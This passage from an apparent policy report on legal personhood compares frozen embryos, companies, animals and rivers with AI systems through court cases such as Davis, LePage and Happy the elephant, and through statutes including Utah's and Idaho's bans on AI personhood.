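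In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that the embryos were neither persons nor property. State law did not treat even a viable foetus in the womb as equal to a person already born, so the court saw little basis for treating a cluster of four to eight cells as a person. Justice Daughtrey added that the trial judge's ruling would have outlawed IVF in the state. The court took a middle position from the ethics committee of the American Fertility Society, a doctors' organisation, and placed embryos in an "interim category" that deserves "special respect" because they might develop into people. The couple had an interest similar to ownership, because they could decide what happened to the embryos.

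The court then held that judges in such disputes should follow the couple's current wishes, or a prior agreement if the two now disagree. Without one, judges should weigh each side's interests, and the person who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win if the other has another reasonable way to become a parent. By then Mary Sue and Junior had both remarried, and she wanted to donate the embryos to a childless couple. Junior, whose parents had divorced when he was five and who grew up in a boys' home, did not want a child of his to risk the same. The court ruled for him, and the clinic was free to discard the embryos.

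The court put the embryos in a category that deserved special respect and then let the clinic discard them, so the category seems to have given them very little protection. Daughtrey almost admitted this when she wrote that it was "not an altogether helpful question" whether they were property. The main issue was whether one person could make another a parent. The category may have been more useful because it meant that a judge did not have to treat the embryos as children with a best interest or divide them as ordinary property.

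British law would have led to the same result through a simpler rule, under which either partner can withdraw consent until the embryo is used. The rule can be harsh. Natallie Evans had embryos created before surgeons removed her ovaries, and her former partner then withdrew his consent. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the British rule in 2007 by thirteen votes to four. Evans would have had a much stronger case under Tennessee's test because she had no other way to have a genetic child. By contrast, a 2018 Arizona law requires judges to give disputed embryos to the spouse who intends to let them develop to birth.

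### How an Alabama statute of 1872 came to cover frozen embryos

Three couples in Mobile, Alabama, had children through IVF and left their remaining embryos in a clinic's freezer. In December 2020 a patient from the hospital in the same building walked in through an unsecured doorway and picked up several embryos. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the embryos fell to the floor and died.

The couples sued the clinic and the hospital under the Wrongful Death of a Minor Act, which allows parents to claim punitive damages when someone wrongfully or negligently causes the death of a "minor child". They also claimed ordinary negligence, in case the courts decided that the embryos were property. The trial judge dismissed both claims. He held that a frozen embryo was not a child, but also that Alabama did not allow compensation for the value of a human life. Damages for distress were available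 only to people who had themselves been hurt or in danger, so the couples had almost no remedy for obvious carelessness.

The Act does not define "child". In 1926 the Supreme Court of Alabama held that nobody could sue over an injury suffered before birth. In 1972 it allowed a claim for a child who was injured in the womb, born alive and then died. A year later it dropped the requirement that the foetus had been viable when injured, and in 1974 it allowed a claim for a stillbirth. In 1993, however, it ruled out claims for a foetus that died before it was viable. In 2006 the legislature extended the homicide statutes to an unborn child "in utero at any stage of development", and in 2011 the court relied partly on that change to allow wrongful-death claims at any stage of pregnancy.

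Nobody challenged those rulings in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024), so Justice Mitchell, writing for the majority, asked only whether the Act contained an unwritten exception for children outside the womb. He found no basis for one in the text. He cited dictionaries, including one from 1864, to show that "child" could include the unborn. He added that a 2018 constitutional amendment making it state policy to protect the rights of unborn children would settle any doubt in the embryos' favour.

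The defendants pointed out that the homicide statutes covered only a child in the womb, and argued that the wrongful-death law should match them. Mitchell replied that the criminal law set a minimum for civil claims, not a maximum. The defendants also warned that IVF would become much more expensive, and Mitchell told them to take that argument to the legislature. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the wrongful-death claims could go ahead.

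Mitchell framed the question in a way that made his answer look easier than it was. Justice Mendheim, who voted with him on the result, objected that nobody had asked for an exception. The defendants had argued that the word "child" never covered frozen embryos. For a century after 1872, IVF was impossible, and "unborn child" meant a child in its mother's womb. Justice Cook, in dissent, wrote that statutes do not evolve and that only the legislature can update them. The majority claimed to be reading the Act's plain words, but without the earlier rulings it is hard to see how those words could have covered frozen embryos. Alabama judges had extended the Act this far over about fifty years, in steps that mostly looked small at the time.

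In an opinion that no other justice joined, Chief Justice Parker relied on Genesis, Aquinas and Calvin to argue that destroying an embryo offends God. In reply to Cook's prediction that the ruling would almost certainly end the freezing of embryos in Alabama, he noted that other countries limited the number of embryos that doctors create or transfer, and that Italy had banned freezing in most cases. The majority left open whether the couples' own contracts might defeat their claims. One couple had told the clinic to destroy any embryo frozen for more than five years, and another had agreed to donate such embryos to research that would destroy them.

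The Tennessee and Alabama courts both looked to their states' existing law on pregnancy. Tennessee's gave little protection before viability, while Alabama's already covered every stage. The courts' disagreement came more from this difference than from their views of IVF. A court's view of a new entity may therefore depend heavily on older rulings about a different subject.

The decision came out on 16 February 2024. Within days the University of Alabama at Birmingham and other providers paused IVF treatment, because some embryos always fail to survive freezing or thawing and each loss might now lead to a claim for punitive damages. Patients in the middle of treatment protested at the state capitol. The governor signed a new law on 6 March.

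The law gives anyone providing or receiving IVF services civil and criminal immunity for the damage or death of an embryo. Makers of IVF equipment cannot be prosecuted, but patients can still sue them for limited compensation, as Pregnancy Justice's *Embryonic Personhood Threatens IVF* (2025) notes. The immunity did not apply to cases already in court. Two of the providers resumed treatment almost at once, but the clinic in Mobile waited because it worried that the law was unclear.

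The legislature did not decide whether an embryo is a child. Legislators who had campaigned against abortion could hardly vote that it was not, and few wanted to be blamed for ending IVF. An embryo in Alabama is still a child under the 1872 Act, but its parents cannot sue the people most likely to harm it, though they could perhaps still sue an intruder. The law worked as a response to an emergency, but it left patients with less protection against careless clinics than an ordinary negligence rule would have.

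### How well has the fourteen-day limit held?

The fourteen-day limit has succeeded as a rule for laboratories. An inspector can enforce it by counting days, and people who disagreed about the embryo's moral status could still agree on whether a laboratory had broken the law. British scientists gained clear permission to do research on embryos up to the limit in return for a ban on continuing past it. About a dozen other countries put the limit into law, and scientists elsewhere mostly followed it as a professional rule. An American advisory board had proposed it in 1979, before Warnock's committee met, but Congress never enacted it.

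The limit is weaker as an account of when an embryo starts to matter. An embryo that could still become twins may already be one individual, just as a plant that a gardener can divide in two is one plant until then. An embryo also feels nothing on the fifteenth day that it did not feel on the thirteenth. The compromise gave very little to those who believe that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards, since they thought the first fourteen days mattered as much as the rest.

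The limit was also easy to accept because for decades scientists could not keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days and destroyed them only because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of twenty-eight days in 2023, and the British licensing authority backed the same limit in 2024. Supporters of the longer limit want to study the third and fourth weeks, when some miscarriages and birth defects begin. After about four weeks, researchers can use tissue from terminated pregnancies instead.

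Critics reply that a limit that moves as soon as scientists can reach it was never a moral limit. The objection is fair if the primitive streak marks a change in moral status. But Warnock's committee mostly presented the limit as a decision that somebody had to take, and a later Parliament can openly reconsider such a decision if it weighs the same interests again. Warnock was wary of reopening the question because opponents of all embryo research might use the opportunity to restrict it further.

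Laboratories can now also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, without eggs or sperm. In 2023 researchers described some that resembled an embryo of about fourteen days. It is doubtful whether the British Act covers them, and days cannot be counted from fertilisation for something that was never fertilised. Dolly's method raised the same problem, but it is much less clear that these structures are embryos. British scientists adopted a voluntary code for this work in 2024.

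### Comparing embryos with AI systems

Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, compares embryos with AI systems. She starts with Idaho and Utah, which have passed laws that treat embryos as human beings for some purposes and other laws that deny personhood to AI systems. Some people argue that an embryo deserves personhood because it may become a person. She suggests that by the same logic AI would deserve it too, since some people predict that AI will come to share human characteristics.

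Kalantry examined the legislative debates and questioned a legislator in each state. She concludes that both states treat human genes as the test of personhood, a test that excludes AI systems but not embryos. But they also expressly kept companies, which have no genes, as legal persons. She thinks this inconsistency makes the laws arbitrary.

Kalantry prefers a theory by the law professor Jessica Berg, under which natural persons are biologically human and born alive. Anything else can be a juridical person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood benefits people and society. Companies pass the second test because they let people pool money and give victims someone to sue. Berg argues that embryos fail both tests because they cannot suffer and because their personhood would restrict abortion and fertility treatment. Kalantry argues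 that present AI systems also fail both, because they are not conscious and because making them legal persons could shield their developers from liability while leaving victims to sue a system with no money. She therefore agrees with Idaho and Utah that AI systems should not be legal persons, though for different reasons, and would reconsider if a future system could suffer.

Her point about liability is good, but it doesn't rule out every form of personhood. A legislature could give an AI system some legal capacities and still make its developer pay for the harm it causes.

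The charge of inconsistency is weaker. A legislator can believe, without contradiction, that every human organism deserves personhood for its own sake and that companies have it only because it is useful. That legislator would still have to explain why personhood could never be useful for AI systems. Berg's theory also makes being biologically human a condition of natural personhood. There is also little evidence that legislators rely on genes. In the passage Kalantry quotes from an Idaho senator's reply to her email, the senator mentions human dignity and a Creator but not genes.

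The comparison of potential is also flawed, because a frozen embryo that becomes a child is the same organism throughout. Its chances may be low, as figures cited in the *Davis* case imply that between about 7 and 16 per cent of transferred embryos led to a birth at that time. But when people predict that AI will become conscious, they usually mean that engineers will build a different system, not that today's chatbots will develop into one. The argument from potential is therefore much weaker for present AI systems than for embryos.

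Berg's theory will not persuade many people who want to protect embryos, because they deny that a being must be able to suffer or think for its interests to count. The theory takes a side in that dispute, whereas Warnock's committee avoided doing so. Berg's theory also gives legislators no way to tell when an AI system has begun to suffer. The committee could choose a number of days because embryologists agreed on when the primitive streak appears, whatever they thought it meant. Researchers have no comparable timetable for AI systems and no agreed sign to look for.

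## Companies, animals and rivers: how non-human things gained protection or rights

Lawmakers made companies legal persons because it was useful, and nobody had to decide when a company begins to matter morally. Many people care about animals and rivers for their own sake, but the law has treated the two differently. Cattle, which Parliament first protected from cruelty in 1822, are still not legal persons in English law, whereas New Zealand made a river a legal person in 2017.

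### Companies: from charters to registration

English merchants who wanted to trade as a single body once needed a charter from the Crown or their own Act of Parliament. After independence, the American states also created companies one at a time, by statute. A charter let a company own property and sue in its own name, and continue after its founders died. Merchants without one could form a partnership, but each partner was liable for all the firm's debts. Getting a charter usually took political connections, and some charters included a monopoly, so the system had many critics.

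In March 1811, when war and trade embargoes had cut off many British goods, New York's legislature let five or more people incorporate by filing a certificate if they planned to make textiles, glass, metals or some other products. The company could raise up to $100,000 and last for twenty years. Britain followed in 1844, after a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone had investigated fraudulent companies. The Joint Stock Companies Act let promoters create a company by registering it, and required large partnerships with transferable shares to register. Parliament wanted the public to know who was behind these businesses.

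The 1844 Act made companies legal persons but left their members liable for the companies' debts. Parliament introduced limited liability, which caps what members can lose, only in 1855. This history suggests that personhood for AI systems need not shield their developers from liability.

By the end of the nineteenth century, one person could own almost all of a company. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. When it failed, the liquidator argued that Salomon should pay its debts because he and the company were really the same. In 1896 the House of Lords held that the company was a separate person and that Salomon owed its creditors nothing.

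### What the Supreme Court did not decide in Santa Clara

American judges later gave companies constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 mainly to protect formerly enslaved people, forbids states to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. California's constitution of 1879 let most property owners, but not railway companies, deduct their mortgages before paying tax. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay and argued that the state was discriminating against it.

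The Supreme Court's opinion in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) did not decide whether companies are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, although the case is famous for deciding that they are. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Waite told them that the justices did not want to hear argument on the question because they all thought the Amendment applied to companies. Justice Harlan's opinion then resolved the case on a narrower ground, holding that the tax was invalid under California law because state officials had wrongly included the fences along the railroad's line in their valuation.

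Waite's remark became well known because the Court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, printed it in a note above the opinion. Davis had asked whether he had recorded it correctly. Waite replied that he had, and let Davis decide whether to mention the remark, since the Court had avoided the constitutional question. The case is therefore good evidence of what the justices assumed, but they never gave their reasons. In 1888 the Court stated in an opinion that the word "person" covered companies, and it soon treated the matter as settled. Justice Black objected in 1938 that nobody had told the people who ratified the Amendment that it would benefit companies.

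Companies have only some of the rights that people have. In 1906 the US Supreme Court protected them against unreasonable searches but not against having to incriminate themselves. In 2010 it held that they may spend money on independent political advertising. Legislatures had made companies legal persons to help people do business, and judges then gave them rights that the legislatures had not debated. The same could happen if a legislature made AI systems legal persons for a limited purpose, such as holding a bank account. It would be hard to reverse, because a state legislature cannot repeal a right that judges have found in the federal Constitution.

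### How judges decide whether an artificial entity is a person

*Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021) examined American court decisions on the legal personhood of artificial entities and counted the conditions judges relied on. Novelli and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the study, report that the most common condition, at 45 per cent, was that a statute supported treating the entity as a person. The right to sue and be sued came next, at 15 per cent. Another important condition was whether the entity was a group of individuals acting together, as a company is.

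Some of the conditions judges used to decide whether a company is a legal person are circular. A company can sue because it is a legal person, so its ability to sue can't explain why it is one. The same is true of the right to make contracts and of constitutional rights. Judges were also inconsistent, and might look for the ability to own property and make contracts in one case and the ability to transact and exist indefinitely in another. They seldom explained why one condition mattered more than another.

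Banteka concludes that these conditions are incompatible with AI entities, so courts should not make them legal persons and legislators should hesitate to do so. Her data support the advice to courts better than the advice to legislators. If the most common condition is a statute, a legislature can meet that condition by passing one, and can grant the right to sue in the same statute. The figures also describe the reasons judges gave in past cases about other entities, not how likely a judge would be to refuse an AI system.

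Comparing AI systems with companies shows that legal personhood need not depend on consciousness or moral worth. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths* that the comparison fails in other respects. People make a company's decisions, and investigators can usually trace them, but even the developers of an AI system may not understand why it acted. He also thinks that business can function without legal personhood for AI systems. American statutes on electronic transactions already treat a contract made by software as binding on the person who used it.

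AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* suggests that company-style personhood could make it possible to penalise AI systems directly, a use that Chesterman's objections do not fully address. An AI system that owned assets could lose them if it broke the law, and a judge could cut off its access to computing power. Such penalties might influence a system that pursued goals and needed resources, even if it could not feel fear. The overall effect on behaviour is unclear, as the article acknowledges. Fines deter companies because the owners lose money and the managers may lose their jobs. An AI system might have no owner who would lose money, and whether the system responded to a fine would depend on how its developers had trained it.

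### Protecting animals without giving them rights

At common law, domestic animals were property, so someone who injured a neighbour's horse wronged the neighbour, while a man who beat his own horse usually committed no offence. Several bills against cruelty failed before Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP, persuaded Parliament to pass one in 1822.

Martin's Act made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treat horses, donkeys, sheep and cattle. Magistrates could fine offenders between ten shillings and five pounds, and send anyone who did not pay to prison for up to three months. The Act did not cover dogs or cats, and judges held that it did not cover bulls either. Parliament did not ban bull-baiting until 1835.

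Anyone could complain to a magistrate, so the owner's consent no longer settled the matter. But the animal had no claim of its own, and the fine went to the Crown. Enforcement depended on people willing to prosecute, and in 1824 Martin and others founded a society to do so, which later became the RSPCA. In this report's terms, the Act created a protection, not a right. The protection has lasted, and later statutes have extended it to many more animals.

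New York's legislature has given animals more protection without making any of them a legal person. State law forbids torturing, neglecting or abandoning animals. Owners can set up a trust for a pet, and divorce judges may consider a pet's best interests. In 2017 the legislature banned most uses of elephants in entertainment, with an exception for accredited zoos.

### The case of Happy the elephant

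Happy, an Asian elephant, was captured when she was about a year old and had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when her case reached New York's highest court. Other elephants had fatally injured her first companion, and another companion fell ill and died. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because the two did not get on. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group that has also sued over Utah's nonpersonhood statute, asked a judge to order Happy's move to a sanctuary.

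The group relied on habeas corpus, an old common-law procedure that lets a prisoner, or someone acting for the prisoner, demand that a court review the detention. It did not claim that the zoo was breaking any animal welfare law. The group argued that Happy was entitled to liberty because elephants are self-aware and direct their own behaviour. Elephants also remember, solve problems and show signs of empathy. Hardly anyone in the case disputed that they have these abilities.

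In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals rejected a habeas corpus claim on behalf of Happy, an elephant, by five votes to two (King, 2022, *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*). Chief Judge DiFiore held that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", and that an animal's intelligence is irrelevant. She added that legal persons usually have duties as well as rights, and that animals cannot be held to duties. Companies can be held to duties, but they cannot use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a company in custody.

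DiFiore also noted that the group wanted to move Happy from one form of captivity to another, whereas the procedure normally leads to release. Her main practical concern was where such a right would end. She asked about dolphins and dogs, and about the pigs and chickens that farmers keep in far tighter conditions than Happy's. She thought that judges had no standard for deciding which species qualified or who could speak for them, and that the legislature should deal with such questions.

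Judge Wilson, dissenting, answered her with the history of habeas corpus. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, the judge in *Millar v Taylor*, freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose captor was about to ship him to Jamaica for sale. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight people whom a Virginian claimed as property. Wives and children with almost no legal rights had also used the procedure. Wilson argued that judges had helped captives whom the law did not yet treat as full persons, and had sometimes moved children from one household to another instead of releasing them. He stressed that he was not equating these people with elephants.

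He also rejected the argument about duties, since babies have rights but no duties. He thought animals already had rights, because a statute that forbids people to capture an eagle gives the eagle a right not to be captured. DiFiore drew the opposite conclusion from New York's animal welfare statutes, because they distinguish animals from persons. They disagreed largely about whether every protection implies a right.

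The majority claimed that humans have this liberty because they are human. In her dissent, Judge Rivera called this circular, since the court had to decide whether anyone else could have it. Both dissenters would have let the case continue, and Rivera would have ordered Happy's transfer.

The dissenters had the better argument about duties, but neither gave judges a usable test. Wilson proposed that a judge weigh the captivity's value to the zoo and society against the harm to the animal. He insisted that a ruling for Happy would not entitle any other elephant to a transfer. But campaigners would surely have brought more cases, as DiFiore predicted. The problem would be worse with AI systems, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same system.

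### The Colorado elephants

The same campaign group asked a court to move five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, from a zoo in Colorado Springs. The trial judge had to accept the group's factual claims at that stage, and agreed that on those facts the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. But he dismissed the case because the zoo was not breaking any law and habeas corpus did not apply to animals.

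The six justices who heard the appeal agreed with him. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society and Bob Chastain* (2025), Justice Berkenkotter explained that the Colorado statute defining who may use habeas corpus refers to "any person". She thought legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to make the "monumental change" of including animals. She added that the group's case rested mainly on opinions by individual New York judges, and that courts had rejected all its petitions.

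Colorado's general definition of "person" includes companies, trusts and any "other legal entity", so the text alone does not support Berkenkotter's conclusion that the word is limited to human beings. Her point about silence is stronger. In New York, however, judges define the scope of habeas corpus and the legislature cannot cut it back, as DiFiore accepted. The New York judges therefore had much more choice than the Colorado judges, and could have ruled for Happy without a new statute, but chose not to.

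A few judges elsewhere have recognized rights for animals. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. In a 2020 case about a solitary elephant who later went to Cambodia, the Islamabad High Court wrote that animals have natural rights. Not many other courts have followed these rulings.

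### Speaking for animals

An elephant cannot tell a court what it wants, so someone has to decide for it. The trial judge in Colorado doubted that the campaign group should speak for the elephants, because it had not shown that it was better placed to do so than the zoo. In Happy's case, the group's experts described what elephants in general need. The zoo's staff, who knew her, replied that even short moves distressed her and that a transfer would endanger her health. Both sides also had their own reasons for wanting to keep or move her.

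Unlike an elephant, an AI system can make a request in words, but the request is weak evidence of what the system wants, or whether it wants anything, because developers train chatbots on human writing and can train them to express or deny wishes. People are also easily persuaded. Chesterman recalls that users of Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, often believed it understood them even after learning that it only rephrased what they typed. The evidence about elephants is less direct but more reliable in one respect, since they share many features of our nervous system and nobody has trained them to talk about their feelings.

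The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) argues that lawmakers must first decide whether AI systems are more like tools or more like animals, and recommends treating them as tools. This is a sensible starting point for liability, since the developer remains responsible for a defective product. But it settles less than the institute suggests, since Parliament had reason to protect horses in 1822 even though the law treated them as property.

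### A committee on sentience

British law gives animals' welfare a role in policymaking but does not let animals sue. The EU's treaties describe animals as sentient, meaning they can have feelings such as pain, and require governments to take their welfare into account. After this duty stopped applying to Britain because of Brexit, campaigners demanded a replacement, and Parliament passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in 2022.

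The Act created the Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animal welfare. The responsible minister must respond to Parliament within three months. The committee cannot block a policy, and the Act does not ban any treatment of animals.

The bill originally covered only animals with backbones. The government then asked a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to review the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team looked for signs such as pain receptors connected to the brain and a willingness to give up something valuable to avoid injury. It found enough evidence to recommend including these animals, and Parliament did. The change gave them no new protection, but officials now had to consider them.

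A similar committee could examine evidence about AI systems before anyone agreed on their legal status. It would need different methods, because AI systems have no pain receptors and may have learned from human writing how a creature in pain behaves. Britain's existing committee could not do this, because the minister can extend the Act by regulation to more invertebrates but not to machines.

### The Whanganui River

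The Whanganui River in New Zealand's North Island has more legal capacities than any elephant, although a river has no feelings to assess. The Māori tribes who live along it regard it as an ancestor. They had protested since the nineteenth century as the government took control of the river, allowed others to remove its gravel and later diverted water for electricity. A lawsuit over who owned the riverbed began in 1938, and the tribes lost it in 1962.

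In 2014 the tribes and the government signed a settlement of claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Parliament enacted the settlement in March 2017. The statute recognises the river from the mountains to the sea as a living whole called Te Awa Tupua, and gives it "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The government transferred its parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua. It also paid the tribes NZ$80 million in compensation and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health.

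Two people act for the river, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. They must promote its health and well-being, and they can own property and go to court on its behalf. The statute was easier to pass because it left private property and existing permits alone, but this also meant it helped the river less, since the power company could keep diverting water under its permits.

Personhood here settled a dispute about ownership. The tribes saw the river as an ancestor rather than as property, and the government did not want to give them ordinary title to a major river. If the river owned its bed, neither side had to accept the other's claim. The law has lasted, and New Zealand has since made a mountain a legal person in another settlement. But the law is weak evidence that legislators will recognise an entity for its own sake, because the people who asked for it were a wronged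 community with a treaty to rely on.

### The Ganges

The New Zealand statute received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, declared the Ganges and its main tributary, the Yamuna, legal persons. The case had begun as a complaint about illegal building on public land beside a canal. The judges were frustrated that governments had failed to protect the rivers.

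The judges drew an analogy with Hindu deities, which Indian courts had long treated as legal persons, so that a temple's god could own land while a human manager looked after it. Many Hindus worship the Ganges as a goddess, and the judges thought its condition called for similar treatment. They appointed three officials as its guardians: the head of the national programme to clean the river, and the chief secretary and the advocate general of Uttarakhand.

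The state government appealed. The Ganges flows through several other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. The ruling also gave the river liabilities, and the state asked whether the families of people who drowned in a flood could now sue the guardians for damages. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July, less than four months after the High Court made it.

The New Zealand negotiators had spent years on questions that the Indian judges had to answer in one judgment, such as who would pay and which existing rights would survive. A court that creates a new legal person cannot easily give it a budget or bind governments outside the court's jurisdiction. A statute does not guarantee success either. Voters can also create rights for a river by ballot, as those in Everett, Washington, tried to do for the Snohomish.

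Guardians would be just as important for an AI system with rights. Uttarakhand's guardians worked for governments that had failed to keep the river clean, and a developer appointed as guardian would have a similar conflict of interest. The developer would know the system best, but would lose money if it decided the system should do less work. New Zealand reduced the problem by letting two sides with different interests each choose a guardian. It is not obvious who the other side would be for an AI system.

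## What the law has so far said about the status of AI systems

AI systems are not legal persons in any major legal system. The European Parliament came closest to changing this in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons".

### Electronic persons in the European Union

The proposal was about compensation, not the robots' welfare. Members of the Parliament worried that a robot that had learned from experience might injure someone, and that the victim might be unable to prove anyone at fault. Their resolution, which passed by 396 votes to 123, listed several remedies for the Commission to study. Producers or owners might have to buy insurance, as drivers do, and a fund might cover uninsured harm. People who paid into a fund might have their liability limited. The last remedy was electronic personhood,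 under which the robot itself would owe the damages, presumably paid from insurance or a fund.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of personhood would fit. Legal status like a human's would give robots claims to dignity and pay, while status like a company's would still require people to direct the robot.

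The point about dignity was weak, because nobody had proposed giving robots all the rights of a human being. The comparison with companies was stronger, since victims would be worse off if they had to sue a robot with no money instead of its manufacturer.

An expert group advising the Commission also concluded in 2019 that electronic personhood was unnecessary. In October 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea, declaring in another resolution on liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

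EU law now treats AI mainly as a product. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. A new product liability directive, passed the same year, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. Manufacturers can also be liable for what a system learns after sale, as long as they still control the system. These rules deal with most of what worried the Parliament in 2017 without making robots legal persons. The Commission also proposed a directive to help victims prove fault, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

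### Can a machine be an inventor or an author?

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has asked patent offices in more than a dozen countries to accept an AI system called DABUS as an inventor. He said it had devised a food container and a flashing emergency light without human help. He claimed the patents for himself, as the owner of DABUS.

In 2022 an American federal appeal court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the inventor in his patent applications. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in ordinary legal usage means a human being, and it uses the pronouns "himself or herself" for an inventor. The judges saw no need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention and any rights of AI systems. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

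The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result that December. Under the Patents Act 1977, an inventor must be a person, and anyone else who claims the patent must have obtained the right to it. Thaler relied on an old rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The court replied that the rule applies to physical things, not to ideas for inventions. It also stressed that it was interpreting the present Act, not deciding whether machine-made inventions should receive patents.

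Thaler had some success elsewhere. South Africa, which does not examine the merits of patent applications, granted him a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. The same year an Australian judge also accepted DABUS as an inventor, reasoning that "inventor" could describe a thing that invents, just as "dishwasher" describes a thing that washes dishes. Five appeal judges reversed his decision in 2022. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that only a human can be an inventor, but let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

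Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with another of his systems as its sole author. A federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim in March 2025. The American copyright statute does not define "author", so the court looked at how the rest of the statute uses the word. Copyright belongs to the author from the start, so an author must be able to own property. It usually lasts until seventy years after the author's death, and the author's spouse and children can inherit certain rights. These provisions make no sense if the author is a machine. The judges mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and thought Congress could deal with such machines when they existed. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

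These rulings are weaker evidence about AI rights than they may appear. The judges were interpreting the wording of particular statutes, which a legislature could change without making the machine a person. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for example, defined the author of a computer-generated work as whoever made the arrangements for creating it. The Australian judge who accepted DABUS as an inventor also thought that the patent would go to Thaler, so the AI would have been named as the inventor but had no right to enforce.

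### The statutes that deny personhood

Some American states have legislated directly on the status of AI systems, and Idaho was the first. *Idaho Code § 5-346* (2022) forbids granting personhood to "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. It preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022.

That exception leaves a difficult case, in which someone might set up an ordinary company and let software make all its decisions. The company would be a legal person, but the software would not. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites an article by Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the status of such companies.

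In 2023, North Dakota considered a stricter bill that would have denied personhood, and any right that goes with it, even to companies and government bodies. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" that excludes AI. Liebman points out that this law only defines the word for the state's statutes, though lists of states that forbid AI personhood often include North Dakota. A later statute could define "person" differently for its own purposes.

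Utah's law is the most elaborate. It took effect in May 2024, and 58 members of the state's House voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *H.B. 249 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024). The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories:

- artificial intelligence
- inanimate objects
- bodies of water
- land
- real property, meaning buildings and other permanent structures
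- atmospheric gases
- astronomical objects
- weather
- plants
- nonhuman animals
- any other living thing that is not human, such as a fungus

The ban applies to courts, local councils, agencies that make rules or decide cases, and the legislature itself. Companies are not on the list.

It is not entirely clear what Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI systems covers. The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another person, such as a company. If that means the whole set, Utah could still give an AI system one narrow right, but if it means any right at all, even a small legal entitlement would be barred. The first reading reflects the cluster view of personhood and the second the singularist view, and the drafters did not choose between them. On either reading, Utah could still pass a law against mistreating AI systems, unless a court decided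 that every protection creates a right.

Nine states have introduced or passed bills against recognising AI systems as conscious or as legal persons, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Rost heads an organisation called The Harder Problem. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, sending it to the state Senate. When Rost wrote, later that spring, bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the last three copied Utah's eleven categories and its definitions.

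Some of the new bills address what AI systems are like as well as their legal status. According to The Regulatory Review, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that AI systems are not conscious or self-aware and have no similar traits of living things. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law.

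The declarations about consciousness are the weakest part of these bills. A legislature can decide who may own property, but it cannot make a machine conscious or unconscious by voting. The law treats companies, which feel nothing, as persons, but not elephants, which can suffer, so a state can deny AI systems personhood without taking a position on whether they have feelings.

### What the sponsors wanted

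Supporters of these laws have given three main reasons, which do not all justify the same law.

One aim is to keep companies responsible for their products. The sponsor of the Oklahoma bill wanted to stop them from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sought the money from a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 it rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

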